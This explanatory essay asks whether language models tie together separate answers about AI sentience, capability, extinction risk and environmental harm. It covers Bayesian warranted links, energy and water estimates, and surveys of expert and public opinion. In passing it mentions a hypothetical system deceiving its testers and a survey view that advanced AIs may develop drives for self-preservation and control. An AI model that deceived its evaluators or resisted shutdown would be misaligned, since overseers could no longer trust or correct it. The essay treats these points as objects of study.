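# Do language models treat separate questions about AI as one ideological package?

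## The four questions and what would make the answers a package

Large language models are programs that write text by predicting how a passage will continue. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them, and people ask these chatbots about nearly everything, including AI. Four questions about AI recur in public debate: whether AI systems are sentient, how capable they are, whether they threaten human survival, and how much environmental harm they cause. Someone who knows a person's view on one question can often guess their views on the other three, even when the questions depend on largely unrelated evidence.

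People who follow the debate about AI will probably expect someone who says that chatbots waste water to also say that chatbots cannot reason, are not conscious and pose no threat to humanity. Bender and Hanna, a linguist and a sociologist, hold roughly this combination of views. In *The AI Con* (2025), they dismiss estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe as "based in fantasy rather than data". In the publisher's cover text, the answer to whether AI will take over the world is "no", and the answer to whether scientists have created something that thinks on its own is "they wish". According to the technology news site GeekWire, the book also counts a drain on energy and water among AI's harms.

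An argument connects some of these views. Eye magazine quotes Bender and Hanna's observation that people worried about humanity's future ought to be pushing for decarbonisation, while the industry is racing to build ever larger models that use more energy. That is a reason to doubt the sincerity of some people who warn about extinction. It is a much weaker reason to think the warnings are false, and it has no bearing on whether AI is conscious.

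Other writers suspect that people hold these views together largely because of social pressure. Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, in a 2026 essay from a Boston University philosophy lab, argue that being against AI has become an identity signal in some circles, so people pick up whatever criticisms are at hand. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* (2026) describes a system of "buttressed beliefs" that grew together because each is hard to sustain alone. The pattern has many exceptions. Senator Bernie Sanders, a prominent figure on the American left, hosted a panel on AI as an existential threat, which Bender and Hanna (2026) treated as a descent into "doomerism" in their podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*. Willison recounts in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* that when the journalist Casey Newton sorted the field into people who think AI is fake and people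 who think it is dangerous, Benjamin Riley replied that the sceptics alone form at least nine groups.

Language models learned from the writing of all these people. A model that has just told a user about data centres straining a town's water supply might then rate AI as less capable, or less dangerous, than it otherwise would, even though nothing about the water supply justifies the change.

### Four claims that can be scored

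Answers to "Is AI dangerous?" are hard to score because two people can both say yes and mean different things. A scoreable claim specifies a system, a date and a unit, so that each answer is a number we can compare with others. The answer to each question below is a probability between 0 and 100%.

| Question | Scoreable claim | Nearby claim that needs its own score |
|---|---|---|
| Sentience | At least one AI system on public release in December 2026 has subjective experience. | AI systems should have legal protection. |
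| Capability | An AI system on public release in December 2026 can complete, unaided, at least half of the software tasks that take a skilled professional a full working day. | Some AI system will outperform skilled professionals at nearly all computer-based work by the end of 2030. |
| Human survival | Before 2100, AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. | Governments should regulate AI more strictly. |
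| Environmental harm | AI accounts for more than 1% of the electricity the world uses in 2026. | One short chatbot answer uses more than one watt-hour. |

Engineers can measure electricity, but nobody has an agreed test for subjective experience, so we can't mark answers about sentience right or wrong. The sentience claim is still precise enough for us to check whether a model's answer changes when it should not.

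The right-hand column matters because people so often run the paired claims together, and on energy both sides of an argument can then be correct. Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, collected 134 published estimates of the energy that AI systems use to do a task. The reference value for a short chat answer is 0.34 watt-hours. An answer from a model that reasons at length takes 4.7, and a task delegated to a coding agent, which calls a model many times over, takes about 150, though that last figure rests on a single analyst's estimate. Bahi also gives a rule for getting from one user to the power grid. If each of a billion people uses *E* watt-hours a day, the average draw in gigawatts is

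*P* = *E* / 24.

A billion short answers a day therefore need only about 14 megawatts. If a billion people each used twenty short answers and ten agent tasks a day, the total would be about 63 gigawatts, close to the average draw projected for all the world's data centres in 2026. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026), reports that the energy for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. It also reports that data centres' total consumption grew 17% in 2025 and should roughly double, from 485 terawatt-hours that year to 950 in 2030.

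Even the energy estimate for a single chat prompt depends on what the analyst counts. Elsworth and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, note that such estimates differ by an order of magnitude. According to Bahi, they measured 0.24 watt-hours for a typical Gemini text prompt when counting the whole system and 0.10 when counting only the active AI chips.

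The claim that "chatbots waste water" is even more ambiguous, because it could refer to any of several quantities. Masanet (2026), in *Estimating data center water use*, distinguishes the water withdrawn from a river or aquifer, the water a facility takes in, the water it discharges, and the water it consumes, which is intake minus discharge. Analysts must also decide whether to include the water that power stations use to generate the electricity. In a US case study, Masanet found that such study design choices could change the result roughly 24-fold. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) estimates that its own research consumed 15,887 cubic metres of water, all of it at power plants and none through the data centre's closed-loop cooling.

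On capability, people often confuse claims about what systems do now with forecasts. A claim about current systems can be true even if a forecast built on it is wrong, or false even if the forecast is right. The magazine *n+1*, in a passage that Transformer quotes, said in 2025 that progress was already slowing and predicted that it would stall. A reader could reject that forecast and still share all of the magazine's complaints about the systems of the day. People also confuse performance with understanding. Bender holds that a system trained only on the form of language cannot, in principle, learn meaning. This claim is about understanding, so no benchmark score could refute it, and it does not settle which tasks a system can complete.

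People confuse sentience with intelligence just as easily. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes the lines between human-level AI, superintelligence and artificial consciousness as fluid, with fears of extinction attached to all three. In *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, VanRullen (2025) defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and phenomenal consciousness as the felt side of experience. VanRullen treats them as separate axes, so a system could be high on one and low on the other. What society owes a conscious machine is a further question. The survey in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) covered both whether AI is or will become capable of thought and consciousness and whether it will need protections like human rights. Of the practitioners, 42% strongly rejected the claim that it will need such protections.

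The question about the risk to survival adapts a tested wording. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, took it from a survey of AI researchers, which asked for the probability that AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The original sets no deadline, so the table adds one. Support for regulation needs a separate score because people have many other reasons for it. Bender and Hanna don't believe the extinction estimates, but they want people to resist AI products, partly because of the wrongful arrests that followed false facial-recognition matches in Detroit. Someone else might put the risk at 10% and still not trust any regulator to reduce it.

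### What separates a package from a reasonable set of views

Political scientists use the word *constraint* for how well a person's opinion on one issue predicts their opinion on another. If knowing someone's view on AI's water use helps predict their view on extinction risk from AI, there is constraint between the two. The term is neutral, since people may have excellent reasons for holding two views together.

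A *warranted link* is the amount by which a change in one answer should change another, given the evidence connecting them. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI could cause extinction only if it comes to outperform people at nearly everything, and puts the risk at 10% in that case. If new evidence raises the forecaster's probability of such AI from 20% to 60%, their estimate of the overall risk should rise from 2% to 6%, a warranted change of four percentage points. If the forecaster instead jumps to 30% or stays at 2%, something other than the evidence has influenced the estimate.

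For some pairs of questions, the answer to one should barely affect the answer to the other. For example, a company could move a model, unaltered, from a data centre with evaporative cooling towers to one with closed-loop cooling. On-site water use would fall, but the move wouldn't change the model's ability to reason or whether it is conscious.

A *spurious correlation* between two answers comes from a third factor, not from one answer bearing on the other. For example, anger at technology companies could lead people to accept both the highest available figure for AI's water use and the lowest available estimate of what chatbots can do. The two answers would then correlate across a population even though neither supports the other.

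A *package* is a set of answers that occur together more often than logic, evidence or shared facts would justify. Someone who concludes that chatbots cannot reason because data centres use a lot of water holds one. The definition includes shared facts because some people are better informed than others. A person who follows recent measurements may be right about both energy and capability, and those answers will correlate without anyone having taken a side. The answers in a package need not be consistent. Masley, in *An armchair diagnosis of the chatbot moral panic*, describes meeting people who think chatbots are useless and incapable by definition of producing anything of value, but also somehow demonic, which is hard to reconcile with their being so ineffectual.

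*Decoupling* means answering each question on its own evidence, so that answers change together only as much as the warranted link between them requires. A decoupled model that is given a higher figure for water use raises its estimate of environmental harm but does not change its probability of machine consciousness. It still treats questions as related when the link is warranted, so keeping the risk at 2% in the forecaster's case above would also be a failure of decoupling.

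### How a model comes to have an answer

A developer first trains a model to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in an enormous body of human writing, adjusting the model whenever it predicts badly. To predict well, the model has to learn facts about the world and which statements tend to appear together. Kumar and colleagues' four-sentence summary of the standard case against AI goes from "stochastic parrots" (Bender's phrase for systems that string words together without meaning) to electricity, water, and theft from artists. A model trained on many essays that follow this sequence will predict the next one better if it has learned the sequence, and at this stage the training doesn't reward it for working out whether one complaint supports another.

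In post-training, the developer trains the model further, towards responses that people prefer and towards the developer's own policies. Anthropic describes its written constitution for Claude as a crucial part of training that directly shapes the model's behaviour. Under *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Claude should give balanced information on political questions and be factually accurate on sensitive ones. A developer can also decide how a model handles a single question. For example, OpenAI chose to have ChatGPT leave open whether it is conscious, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaves the question of AI consciousness consciously unanswered*. Such choices could break an association between answers that the model learned from human text, because one answer would now follow a policy while the others still followed the text. They could just as well create associations that no human group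 has.

The prompt comes last. It includes the user's question and often hidden instructions from the business that runs the product. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. In a March 2026 account of the Spec, OpenAI describes a chain of command that runs through the Spec and the instructions of OpenAI, developers and users. Anthropic likewise lets businesses change some of Claude's even-handed defaults. The same model may therefore give different answers about AI in different products.

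An "answer" here means a model's output under stated conditions. In Kauk's study, for example, each model received one English prompt as a single message, with no hidden instructions, no web access and the default sampling settings, and answered it five times. The repetition matters because a model usually picks its words partly at random. When asked to name the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe, the models gave the same cause all five times in 72% of the combinations of model and reasoning setting.

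Kauk adds that "model outputs are not beliefs". A person's belief ordinarily persists from one conversation to the next and guides what the person does, and a single reply shows neither. Anthropic does use the word, warning that training may leave its models with mistaken beliefs, possibly without their being aware of it. A test for packages doesn't have to settle whether models have beliefs, because it needs only comparable outputs collected under the same conditions.

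### Three hypotheses about models

Language models may have no package. Their answers to the four questions would then move together only as far as the evidence warrants, perhaps because post-training has pulled each answer towards the facts or a neutral default. Models may instead copy the human package, as one would expect if their answers came mostly from learning to predict human text. Or they may exaggerate it, producing AI critics and enthusiasts whose answers fit together more closely than those of real critics and enthusiasts.

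Suppose people who are alarmed about AI's water use rate its capability ten points lower on a hundred-point scale than people who are not, after allowing for everything that could justify a gap. If models don't treat the questions as a package, the same comparison among their answers should show a gap near zero. If they copy the human pattern, the gap should be about ten points. If they exaggerate it, the gap should be clearly larger, say twenty points.

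More than one hypothesis could hold for the same model. It might treat the questions separately when asked plainly but give caricatured answers when told to speak as an activist. A model could also have a package that matches no human group, and measuring only whether its answers are more or less strongly linked than people's would miss this. No known study has asked models all four questions together and measured how the answers correlate. Much of the available evidence is about party politics, where the human packages are older and far better documented. A model that exaggerates those packages might not do the same with opinions about AI.

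## Which questions about AI bear on one another

Judging whether a model's answers form a package requires knowing how closely they should be connected. A link between two answers is logical if accepting one requires accepting the other. For example, someone who holds that no machine could be conscious must also hold that no chatbot is. A link is evidential if learning one answer should change the probability of the other. Two answers have a common cause when a third fact about the world causes both, as a cold winter raises both gas bills and cases of flu. A doctor who hears that gas bills are up may reasonably expect more flu, but once the doctor knows the temperature, the bills give no further information about flu. A correlation is spurious when the third factor is in the person answering rather than in the world.

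The four questions make six pairs. Logic alone settles none of them.

| Pair | Kind of link | What connects the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Capability and human survival | Evidential, strong | A system needs great ability to threaten humanity |
| Capability and environmental harm | Common cause | The scale of computing |
| Sentience and capability | Evidential, of disputed size | Abilities that may depend on consciousness |
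| Sentience and human survival | Evidential, weak, of disputed direction | Empathy, capability or mistreatment |
| Human survival and environmental harm | Common cause, weak | The scale of computing, by way of capability |
| Sentience and environmental harm | Almost absent | Only a long chain through computing and capability |

### How far one answer should move another

Let A be a claim whose probability has just changed, and B a claim that A may bear on. *P*(B given A) is the probability that B is true if A is. The overall probability of B is an average of the case where A is true and the case where it is false, weighted by how likely each case is:

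*P*(B) = *P*(B given A) × *P*(A) + *P*(B given not A) × [1 − *P*(A)]

If some piece of news changes *P*(A) and leaves the two conditional probabilities alone, subtracting the old value of *P*(B) from the new one gives the warranted link:

change in *P*(B) = [*P*(B given A) − *P*(B given not A)] × change in *P*(A)

In an invented example, a forecaster puts the risk that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe at 0.12 if very capable AI exists by 2030 and at 0.04 if it does not. The forecaster gives such AI a 0.3 probability of existing by 2030, so the overall risk is 0.3 × 0.12 + 0.7 × 0.04 = 0.064. If news of rapid progress raises that probability to 0.7, the overall risk should rise to 0.7 × 0.12 + 0.3 × 0.04 = 0.096. The increase of 0.032 is the difference between the two conditional risks (0.08) times the change in the probability of such AI by 2030 (0.4).

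The formula fails if the news also changes the conditional probabilities. Suppose the forecaster learns that a laboratory has built a very capable system and that the system deceived its testers. This is evidence about both when such systems will arrive and how dangerous they are. If the 0.12 rises to 0.20 at the same time, the overall risk becomes 0.152, and a forecaster who gives that figure has not overreacted. A researcher who wants to check a model against the formula therefore needs news that bears on B only by changing the probability of A.

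When two claims bear on each other only through a third, the changes in probability multiply. If A raises the probability of C by 0.5, and C raises the probability of B by 0.08, then A raises the probability of B by 0.04. No change can be larger than 1, so adding a step never strengthens the connection and nearly always weakens it.

### Capability and human survival

VanRullen defines existential risk from AI as the threat from a system that has both the capability and the objective, directly or indirectly, to eradicate humanity. This definition makes the risk depend on capability almost as a matter of logic, because a system that cannot carry out long plans cannot carry out a plan against humanity, whatever its goals. He places the dangerous level of ability somewhere between human-level AI and superintelligence. If he is right, progress well below that level matters mostly as a sign of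 how soon systems will reach it. The finding that today's systems can do a day's worth of programming should then change estimates of the risk only by changing forecasts for later systems.

To be dangerous, a capable system also needs a harmful objective. Two people with the same forecast of AI's capabilities can therefore disagree enormously about the risk if they disagree about alignment, the work of making a system's goals conform to chosen principles. VanRullen says no widely applicable alignment technique has yet succeeded. He leaves aside the misuse of AI by people, but that danger also tends to grow as systems become more capable. The IEA, for instance, warns that AI could make cyberattacks easier and more powerful. It also describes AI tools that help grid operators prevent failures, and someone who expects defenders to gain more than attackers could argue that the link between capability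 and risk is weaker, or even negative.

The connection between what AI systems can do and the risk of extinction is the strongest real one among the six pairs, and it justifies part of the combination of views that people find so predictable. A critic who thinks AI systems can do very little has a good reason to think the risk of extinction is low, so we don't need social pressure to explain why those two opinions go together.

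### Does consciousness make AI dangerous?

Popular accounts often assume that machines will become a threat when they become conscious. VanRullen traces this to a confusion between consciousness and intelligence. People see AI's abilities improving and assume that its inner life is developing at the same rate, partly because more intelligent animals seem to have richer experiences. They also tend to feel that conscious beings, unlike unconscious machines, are free and beyond our control.

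The word "aware" makes the confusion easier. Daily Nous' *AI Development and Consciousness* quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who said AI systems were "increasingly self-aware" and would therefore likely start thinking about how they might want to be designed. Clark noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes acted as though it knew it was a tool. That behavior could matter a great deal for safety, but a system could act this way whether or not it felt anything.

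VanRullen's main argument is a thought experiment in which a magic wand makes an existing AI system conscious but leaves its intelligence unchanged. He says the result would be a conscious entity about as clever as a cockroach or a mouse, and that it is hard to see how that leads to doomsday. The comparison understates the abilities of systems that can plan, write and run code by themselves, and he concedes that the animal scale is deceptive. But at any level of ability, making a system conscious without changing its intelligence would leave it as harmless or dangerous as before. He quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who makes the same point about a dangerous program. If you have read its code and seen that it will destroy the human race, learning that it will also be conscious does not change your prediction.

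The wand is the weak point in VanRullen's argument. VanRullen assumes computational functionalism, the view that running the right kind of computation is both necessary and sufficient for consciousness. If that view is true, the wand can't make a system conscious without changing what it computes, and that change may well affect what the system can do. Under global workspace theory, for example, conscious experience is the broadcast of selected information to many parts of the mind at once. Several research groups have built such a workspace into AI systems to improve performance. Consciousness and capability could therefore be distinct but correlated, as height and weight are in people.

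VanRullen accepts this, calling his conclusion a first-order approximation. A white paper by the philosopher Susan Schneider and colleagues, summarised by Daily Nous, distinguishes experience from "functional consciousness", meaning features that resemble conscious processing in people, such as working memory and attention. The paper expects functional consciousness to increase with intelligence. It would matter for safety even in a system with no experience. This supports VanRullen's main point, because the danger would come from what the system does.

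Other theories cut the link between capability and sentience completely. Under integrated information theory and biological naturalism, VanRullen notes, neural networks running on conventional silicon chips cannot be conscious, however able they become. The size of the warranted link therefore depends on how much credence someone gives each family of theories. Suppose a person gives even odds to theories based on function and to theories that rule out conscious silicon. On the first, they think the arrival of very capable AI would raise the probability that some AI system is conscious from 10% to 30%. On the second, the probability is zero either way. The average difference is ten percentage points, so if the probability of very capable AI rises from 0.3 to 0.7, the probability of a conscious one should rise by four points. (These numbers are invented too.)

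### Indirect routes from consciousness to risk

VanRullen cites several researchers who think consciousness might make AI safer, because a machine needs consciousness to feel empathy, and a machine with empathy would be less inclined to harm people. One of them, the neuroscientist Michael Graziano, compares computers without consciousness to sociopaths. At least two companies list artificial consciousness among their aims as a way to reduce existential risk. But VanRullen also points out that the main existential threats so far, such as nuclear weapons and global warming, have come from humans, who are conscious and supposedly empathetic.

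Conscious systems might also be more dangerous. If general reasoning, or the ability to monitor one's own thinking, requires consciousness, then developers could build the most powerful systems only by making them conscious, knowingly or not. VanRullen calls this hypothesis "conscious supremacy", by analogy with quantum computers, which might do some tasks far more easily than ordinary computers. The danger would still come from a system's capabilities, but discovering that it was conscious would be evidence that it had passed a barrier to greater capability.

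He also mentions that people might mistreat an otherwise harmless advanced system because they fail to recognise that it is conscious, and that it might turn on humanity as a result. In his most far-fetched scenario, so many people choose AI companions over human partners that the population fails to renew itself. This scenario depends on what people believe about the machines and would be just as possible if none of them felt anything, so it gives no reason for a view on AI sentience to affect a view on human survival.

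If the most advanced abilities require consciousness (conscious supremacy), and silicon chips cannot support it (a biological theory of consciousness), then AI is not conscious, will stop short of the most dangerous abilities, and poses little threat to human survival. These are three of the sceptic's usual answers, and a person who holds them because of these two premises doesn't have an ideological package. The position is open to evidence, since each general reasoning ability that AI systems acquire makes it harder to hold both premises. It has no bearing on the fourth question, about the environment.

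### What the energy and water figures bear on

Training a larger model, or letting a model reason for longer, takes more computing, which increases both capability and total energy use. That energy use is growing quickly. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030, IEA warns*, reports that the IEA has raised its projection for the world's data centres in 2030 from 950 terawatt-hours in the spring to about 1,000. That figure comes from a scenario based on governments' stated policies (Euronews, 2026, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*).

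These totals cover all data centres, including those that store photographs and process bank payments. Data centres used 1.7% of the world's electricity in 2025, according to figures Masanet cites, and could use 3% by 2030. Whether AI alone passes 1% in 2026 therefore depends heavily on which work an analyst counts as AI. AI's share is increasing. The IEA found that electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025, about three times as fast as use by data centres overall.

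Investment is part of what links AI's capability to its energy use. According to the IEA, the growth of data centres depends partly on what investors expect to earn from AI. If AI turned out to be much less useful than they hope, they would probably build less, and electricity use in 2030 would be lower. Greater capability should therefore go with higher total energy use, whereas critics of AI often pair low capability with high environmental harm. Both can be true, because a company can use a great deal of electricity on a poor product. But evidence that AI is less capable than people thought is, if anything, a reason to lower a forecast of its energy use.

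Energy per query is a much worse guide to either question. In *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025) estimated a median of 0.31 watt-hours for a query to a very large model, with the middle half of their estimates between 0.16 and 0.60. For queries that generate fifteen times as much text, the median was 3.91 watt-hours. In the version published in *Joule*, they add that if 10% of daily requests were this long, total energy use would more than double. With these medians, the average would be 0.9 × 0.31 + 0.1 × 3.91 = 0.67 watt-hours per query.

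Coding agents widen the range further. The estimate of about 150 watt-hours per agent task comes from the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather, who analysed eight weeks of his own work for Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*. His 1,138 typed prompts triggered more than 14,000 calls to the model, which processed 3.2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). About 96% of those tokens were earlier context that the agent was rereading. Hausfather knew the token counts exactly but relied on other analysts' estimates of the energy per token, so the true figure could be anywhere from 60 to 290 watt-hours per prompt.

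Ordinary chat uses a modest amount of electricity, even over a whole year. UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026) describes a UN University study that estimates ChatGPT answers 2.5 billion prompts a day and uses 383 gigawatt-hours a year to do so. That is 0.42 watt-hours per prompt, and less than 0.1% of the electricity that the study attributes to all data centres in 2025. Data centres as a whole can still strain a grid. In Ireland, they used 21% of all metered electricity in 2023.

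The amount of harm also depends on factors unrelated to a model's capabilities. Hausfather calculates in Skeptical Science that running the same work on largely clean electricity would cut its carbon footprint by about 90%. Electricity sources differ widely by region. Kitson reports that by 2030 natural gas should supply around 60% of the electricity for data centres in the United States, coal nearly half of the electricity for AI data centres in China, and renewables about 70% of the electricity for data centres in the European Union.

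Questions about AI's carbon and water footprints also need separate answers. Replacing coal with bioenergy can cut the carbon footprint of electricity by 70% on average but multiply its water footprint more than thirtyfold, according to a UN University study described by UNRIC. The study estimates the water footprint of data centres' electricity in 2030 at 9.3 trillion litres. The consultancy Rystad Energy expects data centres to consume 644 billion litres that year if efficiency doesn't improve much, Down To Earth reports. The UN figure is about fourteen times as large, mainly because it includes the water used to generate power, while Rystad counts the water that data centres consume directly for cooling.

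Even an accurate national total may not show local damage. US data centres withdrew about 35 billion gallons of water in 2023, which the OECD puts at 0.3% of the public water supply, but many of the centres are in regions where water is scarce. New designs may need less water. Masanet describes systems that circulate warm liquid past the chips and cool it with outside air, which could work without evaporating water in most climates for most of the year.

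We can't learn much about whether AI is sentient from how much electricity it uses. A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, while the IEA expects a single advanced server rack to reach the peak demand of 65 households by 2027. If electricity use were a sign of consciousness, the rack would be far more likely to be conscious than the person. The major theories disagree about whether consciousness depends on computation, physical structure or living tissue, but none of them makes it depend on the amount of electricity used. More computing could mean more running copies of a conscious system, if any system is conscious, which would raise the moral stakes but would not make the system more likely to be conscious.

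Energy use and human survival are almost as weakly related. The IEA projects that data centres will account for about 2% of the electricity sector's emissions in 2035, which is a real contribution to climate change but not a plausible way for AI to end humanity. Energy use could still be indirect evidence about the risk. Suppose that learning that AI uses more than 1% of the world's electricity, rather than less, raises the probability that computing is expanding very fast by 0.5. Suppose also that very fast expansion raises the probability of very capable AI by 0.3, and that such AI raises the extinction risk by 0.08, as before. The product is 0.012, so someone who goes from 30% to 70% confidence in the electricity claim should raise their estimate of the extinction risk by about half a percentage point.

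Someone worried about both AI's environmental harm and the risk of extinction may want the same remedy for both, such as a limit on new data centres. That is a good reason for environmental campaigners and people who fear extinction to work together, but it gives neither group a reason to believe the other's claims.

### Who sets the conditional probabilities?

The formula requires two conditional probabilities, and experts disagree about their values for most of the six pairs of questions. If researchers use their own estimates, the test will measure whether the model's answers match the researchers' views instead of whether it treats the questions as a package.

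Researchers could first ask the model for its conditional probabilities, then check whether its answers move accordingly. This is a fair test of consistency, but it can miss a package that is already built into the conditional probabilities. For example, a model might mistakenly state that AI is less likely to be conscious if data centres use a lot of water, and still pass the test because its answers change to match.

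Using experts avoids this problem, but their opinions may also be clustered, and a panel drawn from one camp would build that camp's package into the standard. Averaging across camps doesn't solve this, because the average may be a view that no expert holds. If half the experts think conscious AI would raise the risk to human survival by ten percentage points and the other half think it would lower the risk by ten, the average is no change.

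It is better to keep the experts' estimates separate and use them to set a range before seeing the model's answers. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 2% with very capable AI and 1% without it, while a pessimist says 50% and 10%. If the probability of such AI rises by 40 percentage points, the sceptic's estimate of the risk should rise by 0.4 points and the pessimist's by 16. A model whose answer rises by five points is within that range, but a drop or a thirty-point rise needs some other explanation.

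Because this range is so wide, a test of capability and survival will catch only large errors. Tests can be much more precise for pairs of questions with almost no link, because the experts' disagreements hardly matter there. For example, a researcher can put the warranted link between water use and sentience within a percentage point of zero without first deciding which theory of consciousness is right.

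## How people's opinions about AI cluster

To judge whether language models copy or exaggerate the human package of opinions about AI, we first need to measure how strongly those opinions cluster in people. The political scientist Philip Converse gave the classic account of how political opinions cluster in his 1964 essay *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*. Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman (2026), in *What Societies Are Polarized About*, summarise it as saying that most people do not organise their opinions into an ideological system, and that the people who do are the ones who follow politics most closely. Converse found that a person's opinion on one issue predicted their opinions on others far better among candidates for the US Congress than among ordinary citizens.

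If opinions about AI work the same way, predictable critics and enthusiasts will be common among people who write books and essays about AI and rare among everyone else. Language models learn from writing, and most people never publish anything about data centres or machine consciousness. A model could therefore reproduce its training text perfectly and still link the four questions more tightly than the public does.

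### Principles and loyalty

People's opinions on unrelated questions might go together because they follow from a shared principle. Someone who believes in precaution might oppose both new data centres and the race to build more capable models, and someone who trusts markets might welcome both. Hyrum Lewis and Verlan Lewis reject this explanation of political opinions in *The Myth of Left and Right* (2023). They argue that people first attach themselves to a political group, often because of family, friends or one issue they care about, and then adopt the rest of its positions. In their account, the principle that supposedly unites those positions is a story told afterwards that makes them look coherent.

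If a principle ties people's economic opinions to their social ones, the same opinions should go together in most places where people hold that principle. If loyalty to a group ties them together, the combinations should vary between countries and change when the group changes its mind.

Ibrahim and colleagues' data are a good test of the first prediction. They combined surveys of 2.13 million people in 155 countries and placed each person on several scales, including social liberalism (views on matters such as abortion, homosexuality and immigrants) and economic left–right position (views on redistribution, progressive taxation and welfare). In the 96 countries where they could compare these two scales, the median within-country correlation was 0.01, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. The correlation exceeded 0.1 in only 24 countries. It was highest in the United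 States, at 0.54, followed by Canada, at 0.48. In Hungary it was −0.16, so socially conservative Hungarians lean slightly to the economic left.

In most of the world, knowing what someone thinks about abortion doesn't help you guess what they think about taxes. This is some evidence against the view that a principle connects the two, though the principle may just be popular in North America and rare elsewhere. The comparison also assumes that a given answer means the same thing in every country, and the economic scale did relatively badly when the researchers checked this.

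Converse's claim about attention holds only in some countries. To test it fairly, Ibrahim and colleagues used a random half of each country's respondents to find the countries where social and economic views were correlated, then measured the effect of political interest in the other half. In the ten countries they found, the correlation rose from 0.12 among the least interested third of people to 0.28 among the most interested. In the other countries, the two sets of views were uncorrelated at every level of interest.

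These results concern politics in general, and nobody has run a comparable study on AI. But they suggest that the choice of country will matter a lot. A researcher who compares a model only with Americans is comparing it with the population that has the strongest known link between social and economic views.

Principles could explain only part of a package of opinions about AI. A belief in precaution can be a reason to want limits on both data centres and powerful models, but it doesn't determine how much water a data centre evaporates or whether a chatbot feels anything. The four questions are about facts, so a shared value would make people's answers cluster only by affecting which evidence they look for and how they interpret it.

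### Clusters among researchers

Most figures on opinion about AI are averages for groups, but Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, correlated individual people's answers. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning or AI safety. The 111 who responded rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale.

The answers formed two clusters. In the first, which Field calls "AI as controllable tool", people who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. They wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive sooner. The survey defined AGI as AI better than the best human scientists at technical research. In the second cluster, "AI as uncontrollable agent", people expected advanced AIs to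 develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

Good reasoning would produce much of this clustering. If you expect AI to have no goals of its own, you have good reason to think it won't resist being switched off and that warnings of catastrophe are exaggerated. So although the clusters are clear evidence of constraint, they are weak evidence of a package. The connections may also be fairly loose, because Field counted a statistically significant correlation of 0.25 or more as a link. At 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other.

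The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with safety research. Of the whole sample, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AIs with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Field infers that communicating such ideas better would help. That may be right, but being unworried could also keep people unfamiliar with the research, since those who find one safety argument silly are unlikely to read more.

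Two of the nine statements are close to the questions about sentience and capability. One was that some AIs, now or in the future, may be moral patients, beings whose welfare we should care about. The other was that existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI. Neither appears in Field's network of the strongest correlations, but professional groups differed sharply on both. AI safety researchers averaged 4.29 on moral patients and 3.57 on existing methods, while academics averaged 3.29 and 2.40. On whether catastrophic risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57 and academics 3.27.

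On average, the safety researchers saw AI as powerful, dangerous and perhaps sentient, which could be a three-part package. But all nine of their averages are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven people answered, and Field recruited most of the safety researchers through a single fellowship in Cambridge. Seven people who move in the same circles can't tell us much about why these views go together.

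None of the statements mentioned the environment, so the survey can't show whether Field's clusters include opinions about it. Bender and Hanna, like the people in the "tool" cluster, think the extinction warnings are overblown, but they want people to resist AI products, while the people in the cluster want AGI soon. People who doubt the extinction warnings therefore hold at least two quite different attitudes to the technology.

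An older survey gives a reason to distrust casual impressions of who believes what. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports results from 327 active researchers in natural language processing, the field that produced language models. They were about 5% of those eligible, and the survey took place a few months before ChatGPT came out. Respondents agreed or disagreed with a series of statements, then guessed what share of their colleagues would agree.

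Michael and colleagues found that respondents often guessed wrong about how popular a view was. A large majority rejected the claim that scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in the field, but respondents thought this claim was much more popular than it was. A narrow majority also saw recent large models as significant steps towards AGI. Two majorities of the same group must overlap, so some researchers doubted that scale would be enough but still saw these models as significant progress.

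The field split almost exactly in half on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in a non-trivial sense. A substantial minority thought it plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. These answers date from 2022, before ChatGPT, when models were far weaker than today's, so they are a poor guide to what the same people think now.

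### Where the American parties differ

Polls of the general public give more information about current opinion, though they mostly measure worry. In July 2026, 53% of American adults were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year earlier. Among adults under 30, concern rose from 38% to 60%. These figures come from *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI* (2026) by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago.

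Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026) report in *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI* that Democrats drove much of the increase in concern. About two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned, up from about half in 2025. About half of independents and four in ten Republicans were highly concerned.

Some of this gap probably predates the debate about AI. In the same poll, 92% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans said that climate change is happening, so a Democrat could worry about data centres for the same reasons as about any other large user of energy. But environmentalism is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because only about three in ten adults were highly concerned about meat production or air travel, which also have large environmental footprints.

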